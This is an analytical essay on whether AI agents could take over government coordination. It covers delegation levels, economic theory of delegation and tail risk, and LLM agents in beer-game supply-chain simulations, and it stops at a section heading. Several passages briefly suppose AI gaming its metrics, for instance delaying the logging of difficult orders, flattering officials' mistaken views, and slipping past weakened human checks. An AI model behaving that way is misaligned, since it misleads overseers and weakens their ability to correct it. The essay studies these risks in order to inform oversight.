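# Whether advanced AI could take over the coordination of government functions

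## What governments coordinate and what handing it to AI would mean

Coordination means getting many separate actors to act consistently, by gathering information, allocating resources and settling conflicts between aims. In government, ministries plan supplies, emergency agencies run disaster response, health authorities try to contain epidemics, central banks manage money and payments, and courts settle disputes. Software has helped with parts of this work for decades. AI agents are newer. They pursue a goal over several steps by taking actions, not only answering questions, and some governments, including the United Arab Emirates, already have programmes for using them. The main questions are whether such a system could take over the coordination itself, which functions it would perform better than existing institutions, and what a country would risk by letting it.

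AI could plausibly take over some of the work of coordinating government. The case is strongest for narrow allocation problems where people agree on the aim, results come back quickly, and someone can undo a mistake. It is much weaker where people disagree about the aim, because a better forecast doesn't give anyone the right to decide who goes without. A good deal of government lies between these two, and there AI may be a useful adviser long before anyone has good grounds for giving it more authority.

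### Three jobs in one shortage

Coordination consists of three jobs: knowing the situation, allocating scarce resources, and making a contested trade-off binding on people who disagree. In a hypothetical case, a storm closes a country's main container port for ten days. Most of the next month's supply of an intravenous antibiotic is stuck on ships outside, and hospitals are already running short.

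At the start, nobody has all the information. Shipping lines know which containers hold the drug, wholesalers know their own stock, and each hospital pharmacy knows what is on its own shelves. Hospitals also have a reason to exaggerate their needs, since a pharmacist who expects rationing will order double. So someone has to pool the data and work out how much hospitals actually need.

Suppose officials manage that, and find 6,000 doses for hospitals that would normally use 10,000 before the port reopens. Dividing the doses is a calculation. If hospital $i$ receives $x_i$ doses, and $L_i(x_i)$ is the harm its patients can expect with that many, the task is to choose the $x_i$ that minimise

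$$\sum_i w_i L_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le 6{,}000.$$

Computers have long been good at this kind of problem. A realistic version adds trucks, flooded roads, expiry dates and a second port with two free cranes, which makes it bigger, but it is still the same kind of problem.

The weights $w_i$ express how much harm at one hospital counts against harm at another. With equal weights, most of the doses may go to big city hospitals, where one truck reaches more patients, while a remote district with no alternative gets almost nothing. Some people will call that efficient and others will call it abandonment, and nobody can find the answer in shipping manifests or patient records. Somebody has to choose the weights, and others then have to comply. A hospital must hand over stock it wanted to keep, and an importer must wait while the antibiotic goes first. They will put up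 with a decision they think is wrong only if they accept, or cannot escape, the authority of whoever made it.

Existing institutions don't divide these jobs neatly. Ministries and legislatures together choose aims, write rules and hold budgets, so most of the weights come from them. Emergency agencies mainly gather reports from the field and direct crews, trucks and stockpiles. A central bank would have a small part in the port case, mostly keeping payments moving and lending to banks under strain. Ordinarily, it studies the economy and then settles a trade-off, for instance between inflation and employment, under a mandate from the legislature. Courts allocate little, but they establish the facts of a particular dispute and make the outcome final for the loser too, often long after the storm.

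In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe bureaucracies, markets and democracy as "social technologies", systematic means of reorganising relationships among people. They include large language models (LLMs), models trained on large amounts of text that can reason and act through language, and they deny that even human-level AI would bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They also treat much of the talk about superhuman AI as a myth left over from 1990s science fiction. That seems too quick given what models now do, but their point about relationships still holds. Even if a highly capable AI computed an order to give up a drug, some people would still be imposing that order on others.

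### How much to hand over, and to what

The delegation level is how much a system may do. At the advice level, the system proposes a division of the doses and an official decides. At approval, it prepares the dispatch orders and sends them only after an official agrees. At review, it sends the orders and an official checks them later. At autonomy, it sends them without routine checks.

AI takes over coordination under review or autonomy, when it can act before a person approves the decision. Under advice or approval, a person can still stop a bad order before it is carried out, so the institution keeps the decision even if the software does nearly all the work. The distinction is less clear in practice, because people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which researchers call automation bias. An official who clears four hundred dispatch orders an hour also has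 little real power to veto them. Review is useful mostly to the extent that officials can reverse what the AI has done, and while they can recall a truck, they can't take back a dose that a patient has already received.

The delegation level doesn't specify what kind of system holds the authority, and public debate tends to call very different systems "AI". *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five types. It distinguishes types when a technical difference affects something the public cares about in government: whether outsiders can inspect a decision, whether the person affected can get reasons and contest it, whether it discriminates, whether the agency can run the system, and who is accountable.

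| Type | Where its behaviour comes from | Example | Consequence for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Rules that people write in code | Florida's ACCESS platform for benefit eligibility | Staff can trace a decision, though thousands of rules may interact |
| Glass-box | Rules learned from data, still open to inspection | A regression model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families for risk of child abuse or neglect | Experts can read which factors raise a score |
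| Black-box | Learned rules that even experts cannot usefully inspect | Face recognition | Auditors have to test behaviour from outside |
| General-purpose | Broad training, usually by an outside company | New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners | The agency controls neither the training nor the data behind it |
| Agentic | A general-purpose model that acts in repeated steps | Estonia's Bürokratt, once an LLM directs its queries across agencies | Someone has to watch and intervene while it runs |

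Of these types, agentic systems are a subset of general-purpose systems, which are a subset of black-box systems. The move to agents matters most for AI taking over coordination. With a chatbot, a person can read each answer before using it. An agent working across several agencies may take many steps between human checks, so approving every step soon becomes impractical and overseers have to monitor the process instead.

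Rystrøm and colleagues also checked how well existing research distinguishes these types. They coded 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. Fifty (55%) gave too little detail to classify the system they studied, and 41% drew at least one conclusion broader than that system could support. Nineteen papers clearly studied black-box systems, 11 studied general-purpose ones, and none studied an agent. The lack of agent studies partly reflects a lag, since recent papers have had less time to gather citations, but much of the best-known scholarship on "AI in government" is about risk scores. Findings about officials who see a risk score from 1 to 20 may not hold for officials who supervise an agent that writes persuasive paragraphs and then acts on them.

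### Better than what?

The fair baseline for an AI coordinator (the human, institution or simple rule it is compared with) is the institution that does the job now, with its delays and errors. Every AI system would fail if compared with a perfect coordinator that knew the stock of every pharmacy and could divide the doses within minutes, and so would every ministry. The delays and errors of existing institutions can be large. *AI in government* (Lewis, 2026) points out that after a disaster in the United States, people have to deal with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Small Business Administration and state programmes, each with its own rules, portal and documents. If relief took four months to arrive that way, a system that paid within a week might well be better, even if it made slightly more mistakes.

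The same realism weakens the case for AI too, because an AI system would have to work inside the institution it is meant to improve. Lewis cites the federal Office of Personnel Management, whose retirement files include paper records stored underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. A tool could extract data from scanned files in seconds but hardly shorten the overall wait, because staff would still have to fetch and handle the paper. Lewis calls this "faster inefficiency". A comparison that times only the desk work will overstate the gain when most of the delay is elsewhere.

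Some delay is also deliberate. Notice periods, hearings and appeals slow decisions so that the people affected can object, and anyone who counts that time as waste will overrate a system that skips these steps. The comparison should include simple rules too. If dividing the antibiotic in proportion to last year's use works almost as well as the AI, the AI offers little benefit to justify its risks.

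### What AI agents can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures agents by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the 50% horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. These tasks are largely software work. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work by giving agents real paid freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the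 best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. A 50% horizon is also the task length at which half the attempts fail, a failure rate that is acceptable for a draft someone will check but not for handling a drug shortage.

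Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. METR's newer tests had similar results. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap probably comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions and so works best where a computer can check those results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics and gives this as the reason.

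The port fits this pattern fairly well. One can check whether doses arrived on time and, a few weeks later, whether an estimate of hospital stocks was right, but there is no answer key for whether the remote district deserved more. The gap should not be treated as a fixed limit, though, since scores on freelance projects, which are fairly open-ended, rose about sixteenfold in roughly a year.

Some obstacles would remain even with better models. Lewis wrote in January 2026 that governments were very far from being able to feed everything into one system and let it work out the rest. Lewis's reasons concerned who owns, secures and is accountable for hundreds of thousands of data sources and systems. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a more capable model doesn't settle those questions. Kapoor and colleagues likewise expect the pace to depend on human and organisational change,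 and they regard existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, a synthesis of earlier work, Xavier (2026) warns against equating an excellent benchmark score with institutional reliability, and expects governments to have to decide while the evidence is still partial and late. Many of the systems tested so far are weaker than the models of December 2026, and most had less authority than a takeover would give them. Old results may therefore understate what AI can do. They may also understate the damage it could cause, because when AI only advises, a person can catch its mistakes before they take effect.

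Researchers can use theory to work out when it is better to hand a decision to a better-informed party, but theory alone can't establish whether a given ministry meets those conditions. With simulation, they can run the same storm a thousand times, with and without the AI, and include disasters that nobody would stage in real life. However, the programmer determines how much the simulated hospitals hoard, so the simulation can't show how much real hospitals would.

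When researchers give the same cases to a model and to a group of judges, they can compare the answers directly. They learn less about courts, where parties argue back and the loser has to obey. The answer counted as "correct" is also often just another human decision. Field evaluations study real patients or households, and the best ones use random assignment. This gives a credible estimate of what would have happened under a different decision, though usually for one place and one narrow task.

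Operating records from a system that has run for years show whether it works when it has real authority. But they rarely show what would have happened without the system, and operators choose much of what they publish. A few good years also reveal little about tail risk, the chance of a rare but very harmful outcome, which an average hides. A system that fails disastrously once every fifty years on average has about an 82% chance of getting through its first decade without a disaster. Case reports of harm help with tail risk because they trace step by step how a failure got past the people who should have caught it. They can't give a failure rate, because nobody writes inquiry reports about agencies where nothing went wrong.

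Legal analysis establishes who may delegate a decision and who is accountable for it afterwards, but not whether the delegation would work. Surveys measure what people say they would accept. Their answers change with the wording of the question, and people who say an AI may ration medicine are answering without having experienced it.

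## What theory predicts about delegating public decisions

Long before anyone could build an AI coordinator, economists argued about whether a central board with enough data could run a whole economy. Most of that argument still applies if a machine does the board's work. Economists who study organisations have since examined when to delegate a decision to a party that knows more but wants something slightly different, a narrower problem that fits most ministries better.

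### Could a computer replace the market?

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) started from a problem much like dividing the antibiotic in the port example. A planner who knew every stock, every need and how much each need mattered could solve it by logic alone, moving resources until no swap between two uses would improve matters. Hayek denied that any society faces that problem, because nobody ever has all the data. The knowledge is scattered among many people, often incomplete and contradictory, and some of it is useful only for a moment. For example, a shipper may know of a half-empty steamer, or a manager may know of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Statistics are a poor way to convey such knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave these decisions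 to the "man on the spot".

Someone making a local decision doesn't know what is happening elsewhere, but can get most of the necessary information from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, and hardly any of them need to know whether the cause is a new use for tin or the loss of a mine. Trading also creates some of the information. A pharmacist may not know how much she would give up for another fifty doses until she has to pay for them, so no survey could have collected that number beforehand.

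Hayek and Lionel Robbins had also argued that no planning board could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations behind a plan. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of goods that ran short and cutting the price of goods that piled up. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange called this method old-fashioned because a computer could solve the equations in under a second. He described the market itself as a kind of computer, but a slow one whose prices fluctuate and sometimes never settle. (Chile tried computer-aided economic management a few years later, in Project Cybersyn.) Lange still saw a role for the market, because some problems would be too big for any machine and planners would need to check forecasts against what people bought. But he assumed that somebody could supply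 the numbers for the equations, which Hayek had denied.

Cosma Shalizi, the co-author with Farrell of the essay on social technologies, worked out the computing burden in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). The relevant method is linear programming, which finds the plan with the most valuable output when inputs are limited and everything scales in proportion. With $n$ quantities to choose, $m$ constraints and a plan that comes within $\epsilon$ of the best one, the fastest algorithms Shalizi knew of needed a number of steps proportional to

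$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log(1/\epsilon).$$

If the constraints grow along with the quantities, this is roughly $n^{3.5}$, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. The Soviet Union had some 12 million distinct products in 1983, and Shalizi generously assumed that a problem of that size could be solved in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat each product in each place separately. With only a thousand places, solving the problem would take about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher plan barely helps, because the time depends on $\epsilon$ only logarithmically. Having planners set prices and leave the rest to firms doesn't help either, because finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan.

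Better computing has weakened this objection more than any other. A 2019 algorithm lowered the exponent to about 2.37, at least in theory, so a problem a thousand times larger would take about 13 million times as much work instead of 30 billion. More importantly, few government functions need a plan for everything. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, a reply to critics, Shalizi (2012) stressed that mathematical planning works when planners have good data, a clear objective and a problem of limited scope. Dividing the antibiotic is a problem of limited scope.

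Hayek's point about statistics has lost some force too. In 1945, a central office couldn't use a pharmacist's remark that the spare stock was in the old wing and would expire on Friday until someone had reduced it to a number. An LLM can read ten thousand such remarks in the pharmacists' own words. But it can't read what nobody has written down, and hospitals that expect rationing will still exaggerate their needs. Shalizi saw no good mathematical remedy for people who lie to planners. AI can help by checking a hospital's claim against past deliveries, but the hospital can also use AI to write a more convincing claim.

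Better AI helps least with the lack of an agreed objective. A national planner needs a weight for every product, just as the ministry needs one for every hospital. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who pioneered linear programming, avoided this by fixing the proportions of goods in advance, but someone still has to choose the proportions. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but whoever filled in the details, whether a person or an AI system, would also be making value choices. Perhaps AI could interview every citizen at length and learn what each one wants, but that would record their disagreements precisely without resolving them. Shalizi adds that even when everyone agrees on a plan, they are partly guessing about what they will like, so they need a way to respond once they see the results.

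Hayek's remedy, leaving the decision to the market, is often unavailable to governments. If a ministry let the market allocate a scarce antibiotic, the doses would go to the hospitals with the most money, and the ministry may have stepped in to prevent that. The ministry's officials also lack local knowledge. The knowledge problem therefore counts against AI only where AI is worse than officials at learning what people on the spot know, and officials working with telephones and spreadsheets are not especially good at this.

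### When to trust a better-informed agent

Suppose the ministry has to decide how many doses to send to a region that needs $\theta$. Sending $x$ doses does harm $(x-\theta)^2$, so missing by twice as much does four times the harm. This treats sending too many as equally harmful as sending too few by the same amount, which is wrong for antibiotics but keeps the algebra short. The ministry's estimates are right on average, and their error has standard deviation $s$. If the ministry decides itself, the expected harm is the average squared error, $s^2$.

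An AI agent has better information, so its random error $\varepsilon$ has a smaller standard deviation, $e$. Its objective differs slightly from the ministry's, however, and it always sends $b$ doses too many. That constant gap is its bias. The expected loss from letting it decide is

$$E[(b+\varepsilon)^2] = b^2 + 2b\,E[\varepsilon] + E[\varepsilon^2] = b^2 + e^2,$$

where the middle term disappears because $\varepsilon$ averages zero. The ministry should therefore delegate when

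$$b^2 + e^2 < s^2.$$

With $s = 200$, $b = 100$ and $e = 50$, the ministry's loss is 40,000 and the agent's is $10{,}000 + 2{,}500 = 12{,}500$, so the ministry should delegate. If the bias is 250, the agent's loss rises to 65,000 and the ministry should decide for itself. The break-even bias is about 194.

Bias accounts for four-fifths of the agent's loss in the first case. A perfect forecaster with the same bias would reduce the loss by only another 2,500. Past a certain point, better forecasting therefore hardly improves the case for delegating, and most of the remaining gain comes from getting the objective right. A ministry will also rarely know the exact bias. If it thinks biases of 0 and 200 are equally likely, the average is still 100, but the expected loss is 22,500 because the loss grows with the square of the bias.

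*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) covers the case of an agent that shares the aims of the principal (whoever hands over the decision) but whose beliefs may be wrong. Even then, the principal should prefer delegation in every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" the agent. This means that, for any quantity and any $t$, if she learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least $t$, she comes to expect at least $t$ too. It is hard to imagine a ministry trusting any adviser that far. Weaker conditions are enough for particular contexts, which is a good reason to consider stock ordering and sentencing separately.

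If the bias is constant and known, the ministry can do better than delegating by asking for the AI's estimate, subtracting 100 and deciding for itself, with a loss of only 2,500. This fails with a human agent who anticipates the correction and adds another 100. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal facing such an agent does better to delegate than to take advice, as long as the conflict of aims isn't too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, presumably because an agent that expects a veto adjusts its proposals to get them approved. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, found that when the decision is whether to accept a single project, an uninformed principal does as well with advice as with delegation if the agent's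 bias is small.

Whether Dessein's result applies to an AI system depends on whether the system anticipates how officials will use its reports. A demand-forecasting model doesn't, so officials can correct its bias, and using it as an adviser seems better than delegating decisions to it. An agent trained with rewards for getting its plans accepted might well behave more like Dessein's strategic subordinate.

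Governments also delegate in chains, from a minister to an agency and from the agency to whoever has the information. Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* analyses a minister who delegates to a biased senior officer, who then decides how much to delegate to an informed subordinate. The chain is efficient only if the senior officer's bias lies between the minister's position and the subordinate's. If an AI system were the subordinate, a supervising agency with a strong interest of its own could make the outcome worse than either the minister or the AI would have made it.

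### A small chance of a very large loss

So far the AI's errors have been a few hundred doses at most. Now give it a probability $p$ of failing badly and missing by $M$ doses. Its expected loss becomes

$$(1-p)(b^2+e^2) + pM^2.$$

If the AI in the first case has one such failure in every thousand decisions, with $M = 10{,}000$, the expected loss is about 112,500, nearly three times the ministry's 40,000. Delegating is then the wrong choice, even though the AI performs as well as before in the other 999 decisions. Delegation has the lower expected loss only if the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,600. To be 95% confident of that from a track record alone, the ministry would need to see around 10,900 decisions in a row without a failure. At ten decisions a day, this would take three years, and nobody could change the model in the meantime.

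Officials also make rare, disastrous mistakes, and a fair comparison would include that risk for both officials and AI. Still, the calculation shows why reversibility matters so much. If someone can stop a bad order after 1,000 doses have gone out, the tolerable failure rate rises from 1 in 3,600 to about 1 in 36.

| Case ($s = 200$, $e = 50$) | Ministry's loss | AI's loss | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
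| Bias of 100 | 40,000 | 12,500 | AI |
| Bias of 250 | 40,000 | 65,000 | Ministry |
| Bias of 0 or 200, equally likely | 40,000 | 22,500 | AI |
| Bias of 100, and 1 decision in 1,000 misses by 10,000 | 40,000 | 112,488 | Ministry |
| The same, but someone stops the error at 1,000 | 40,000 | 13,488 | AI |

A hard limit on the size of orders has much the same effect as a recall. Such limits are central to the economics of delegation. In Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*, the principal controls the agent by choosing which decisions to allow. The economists Laussel and Long applied the idea to voters who write a constitution for a future politician without knowing the politician's preferences. In their model, voters do best to set a floor and a cap on policy and let the politician choose anything in between, and the range should be wider when the state of the world is more uncertain.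 For an AI system, the range should probably also depend on how bad the worst permitted order would be.

### Targets and promises

The bias in the formula isn't a fixed property of the machine. A ministry can't simply instruct an AI to minimise harm to patients, because it can't measure that harm in time. It has to choose something it can count, such as the share of orders that arrive within two days. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, then applies: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Book Review* (2014), an essay on the novel *Red Plenty*, gives a Soviet version, in which a factory judged on output does better to make ten million defective products than 9,999,999 excellent ones. (The essay treats this as a lesser problem than allocation, since perfectly good factories could be making the wrong things.)

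The damage tends to grow as the system searches more plans. Suppose each possible plan has a true value $v$ and a measured value $v + u$, where $u$ is the amount by which the measurement overstates the plan's value. If $v$ and $u$ are independent and follow the same normal distribution, then on average only half the apparent advantage of the best-looking plan is real. A system that searches a million plans will find a better-looking one than a system that searches ten, but the measurement will also overstate that plan's value by more. If $u$ can take more extreme values than $v$, perhaps because the AI can delay logging difficult orders, almost none of the best-looking plans' apparent advantage may be real. A more capable system can therefore have a larger bias even if its random error is smaller.

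Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government with the right objective and a perfect understanding of the economy can still do badly by choosing the best action at each moment. In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once houses are there, defending them is the sensible thing to do. People foresee this, so they build. A binding rule would have worked better than discretion. Similarly, if the ministry always rescues hospitals that run out of antibiotics, they have less reason to pay for a reserve.

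More intelligence doesn't solve this problem, because an AI that minimised harm from today onward would rescue the hospital too. An AI system could keep the promise if nobody could override it, but then nobody could stop a catastrophic error either. Kydland and Prescott's argument for binding the system to its commitments therefore conflicts with the tail-risk case for letting someone intervene. The usual compromise is a rule with narrow exceptions, and administrative lawyers have long experience of deciding when officials may use them.

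Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini (2007) asked which tasks a society should give to officials instead of politicians. In their model, politicians want to be re-elected and officials want to look competent. Officials are the better choice for technical tasks where ability matters more than effort, or where it is very uncertain whether the person in charge has the ability. For redistribution, the answer is ambiguous and depends on how well someone can write the official's instructions. The reasoning about ability applies fairly well to AI, but the reasoning about motives doesn't, because an AI system has no career to protect and its behaviour depends on its training and on whoever controls it. The model is therefore more useful for identifying tasks where skill matters than for showing that an AI would use its skill as the public wants.

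### When advice becomes authority

The delegation condition assumes that the ministry knows whether it has delegated. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI the distinction the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. A system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal authority. One remedy in this literature is to have advocates argue opposing sides and let the losing side appeal. For instance, an agency might have a second system argue against the first one's plan.

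*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes the same drift with cases from imperial China. Under the Ming, only the emperor could approve a document in red ink, but secretaries attached a draft reply to each one, and he generally approved it. Niu compares these secretaries to LLMs that draft decisions. Under the Tang, court eunuchs who carried military messages gained power by deciding which reports arrived first, and Niu compares them to software that retrieves and ranks documents. Niu also compares LLMs to courtiers at the Qin court who agreed with a powerful chancellor that a deer was a horse. Developers reward models for answers that people like, so a model may learn to agree with an official's mistaken view.

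In Niu's account, officials who stop checking may be acting rationally. Checking a draft properly means repeating the work that the AI was meant to save, and an official who overrides the system and gets it wrong takes the full blame. Suppose $c$ is the burden of a check, $q$ is the probability of an error, and $H$ is the harm an error does. Checking is worthwhile only when $qH > c$. As the AI improves, $q$ falls and officials check less, so the rare errors that remain are more likely to get through. An official who sets $H$ at the usual harm from an error, rather than the harm in a disaster, will stop checking too early.

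Niu's statistical evidence for the theory is weak. It covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and uses a public database of AI incidents. A rise of 0.1 in a country's online-services score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident in a given year. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and a second test that reached the 5% level used only six countries. As Niu acknowledges, governments with better digital services may have fewer failures anyway. The historical argument is more persuasive than the regression, but it can't show how often the drift happens.

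### Predictions the evidence can test

If the theory is right, delegation should work best where people agree on the objective, feedback is fast and someone can reverse mistakes. Agreement on the objective keeps the bias small. Fast feedback exposes bias and gaming, and it builds the long track record needed to show that failures are rare. Reversibility limits the worst loss. Routine stock ordering has all three advantages. Interest-rate policy has a fairly clear mandate, but its effects can take a year or more to appear. People disagree about the aim of sentencing, and an appeal can't give back months already spent in prison.

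The theory also predicts that AI will add most where the existing institution has the least information, as in the first hours after an earthquake, because the gain depends on $s^2$. Systems that optimise hard for one number should do well on that number and noticeably worse on outcomes that nobody measured. People who approve a system's decisions should catch a smaller share of its errors as it becomes more reliable. Firm limits on what a system may do should reduce its performance only slightly in ordinary years and prevent a great deal of harm in bad ones. If AI turns out to beat existing institutions just as clearly where aims are contested and feedback takes years, then the theory is wrong about when delegation works, and the case for a broad takeover is stronger than the theory suggests.

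## Simulated supply chains run by AI agents

The theory of delegation favours AI most clearly in routine stock ordering. Researchers have tested AI agents on this work mainly with the beer game, a management exercise from the 1960s in which four firms try to keep beer in stock. The agents usually had full autonomy.

### How the beer game works

The four firms form a line, from retailer to wholesaler to distributor to factory. Each week, every firm receives the beer its supplier shipped earlier, fills as much of its customer's order as it can, and decides how many cases to order. In a common version, an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the beer takes another two to arrive. Holding a case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and keeping a customer waiting for a case costs 1.00. The players want the lowest total cost for the chain, but they can't talk to each other, and only the retailer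 sees what customers buy.

Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Nothing else changes, yet the swings in orders usually get larger at each stage from the shop back to the factory, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

Part of the amplification in orders comes from sensible forecasting. Suppose each firm wants enough beer, in stock and on order, to cover four weeks of demand. When sales rise from 4 to 8 cases a week, the retailer's target rises from 16 to 32, so it orders 24 cases, 8 to replace what it sold and 16 to reach the new target. If the wholesaler expects orders to stay at 24, its target rises from 16 to 96 and it orders 104.

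Players make the swings worse by forgetting about beer that is already on its way. Someone who is 8 cases short may order 8 extra, see the same gap a week later and order another 8. If deliveries take four weeks, 32 cases will arrive to fill a gap of 8. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) reports that players in John Sterman's 1989 experiment counted only about 34% of the stock they had on order. The bullwhip effect persisted even when Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later told players how demand would vary, kept prices constant and made sure nobody had to ration stock.

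### AI agents against student teams

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put an LLM agent in charge of each firm and ran each set-up 30 times. Their baseline was 12 student cohorts at Georgia Tech, with more than 100 students in total. They dropped one team whose costs were over 20 times those of any other.

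| Who placed the orders | Average cost over 20 weeks | Cost in the best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams | 3,207 (median 1,735) | 696 (best team) |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 2,171 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 652 |

The best configuration had costs 80% lower than the average student team's. The 67% reduction reported in the paper's abstract is the result for Llama 4 Maverick. The best configuration used a small Qwen model, which appears as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text and Qwen2.5 3B in a table.

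The student average makes the AI agents look better than they were, because a few teams did terribly. The best AI configuration still had costs 62% lower than the median team's, but GPT-5 mini without any help had costs 23% higher. One student team nearly matched the best AI average. Students are also an easier baseline than a professional purchasing department.

Long and colleagues tested four ways to improve performance, and the choice of model mattered most. Capping spending at twice total customer demand reduced costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama and 3% for Qwen. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week reduced costs by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini a lot, but stronger models did worse than with the current week's purchases alone.

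Long and colleagues also reworded the objective, from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of holding and backlog costs. In their results, this lowered GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% but raised GPT-5 mini's by 22% and Qwen's by 70%, although they call the effect on stronger models negligible. An agency that upgrades its model would therefore have to retest its old instructions.

### The same game with different results

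The agents' results also varied considerably between runs, which averages don't show. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times with the same demand and the same prompt. Qwen's average cost was 1,585, but its worst run cost 2,847. GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927, with a worst run of 8,644. The differences between runs grew from the retailer back to the factory and from week to week. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents themselves caused it.

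A simple model shows why the factory is worst affected. Suppose each firm tries to cover $\theta$ weeks of expected demand, gives the latest order a weight of $\lambda$ in its forecast, and makes a random error with variance $\sigma^2$ in its target. With customer demand fixed, the variance of orders from the $k$-th firm in the line is at least

$$2\sigma^2\left(1+\Gamma+\dots+\Gamma^{k-1}\right), \qquad \Gamma = 1+2\theta\lambda+\frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}.$$

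With $\theta = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, $\Gamma$ is 2.6. The variance is $2\sigma^2$ for the retailer and at least 28 times as much, $56\sigma^2$, for the factory. The model allows negative orders, so it is only a rough guide.

One common remedy for erratic answers is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 samples per order, and the runs still differed widely. They concluded that the models had no stable ordering policy and repeated the same mistakes, such as overreacting to backlogs and ignoring beer already on its way. Presumably some votes were close enough to go either way, and overreactions then turned small differences into large ones.

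Capping spending worked much better. For Qwen, it lowered the average cost by 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45%, and the standard deviation fell from 26% of the average to 12%. The lower average differs from what delegation theory predicts, which is that firm limits prevent bad outcomes but make ordinary ones slightly worse. However, setting the cap required knowing total demand in advance, which a health ministry wouldn't know in an epidemic.

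Further training reduced costs the most. Long and colleagues used reinforcement learning on simulated games with random demand, reinforcing decisions that led to lower costs than comparable decisions in other games. Qwen's average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and its worst run cost 1,353. All four firms used one model, which learned from experience in every position. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each firm, the chain did worse than with no further training. Both versions rewarded each decision by the firm's own costs, so pooling experience probably made the difference. Agencies that each train their own agent might therefore coordinate worse than if they had used the models without further training.

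Newer small models can be just as erratic. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) ran a similar four-firm game twice with GPT-6 Luna, using the same demand and settings. In one case, the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand in the first run and 134 times in the second. A fire at the supplier hardly seemed to affect the swings in the factory's orders in the first set of games, but seemed to make them about six times larger in the second. The pilot used three demand sequences of 12 periods each, too few to measure the effect of a fire but enough to show how misleading a single trial can be.

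Amar also found that the software had recorded failed calls to a model as orders of zero, which happened in 22 of one model's 288 decisions in the first round. In a real system, the same fault could leave a hospital without antibiotics because a server timed out.

### A typhoon warning that raised costs

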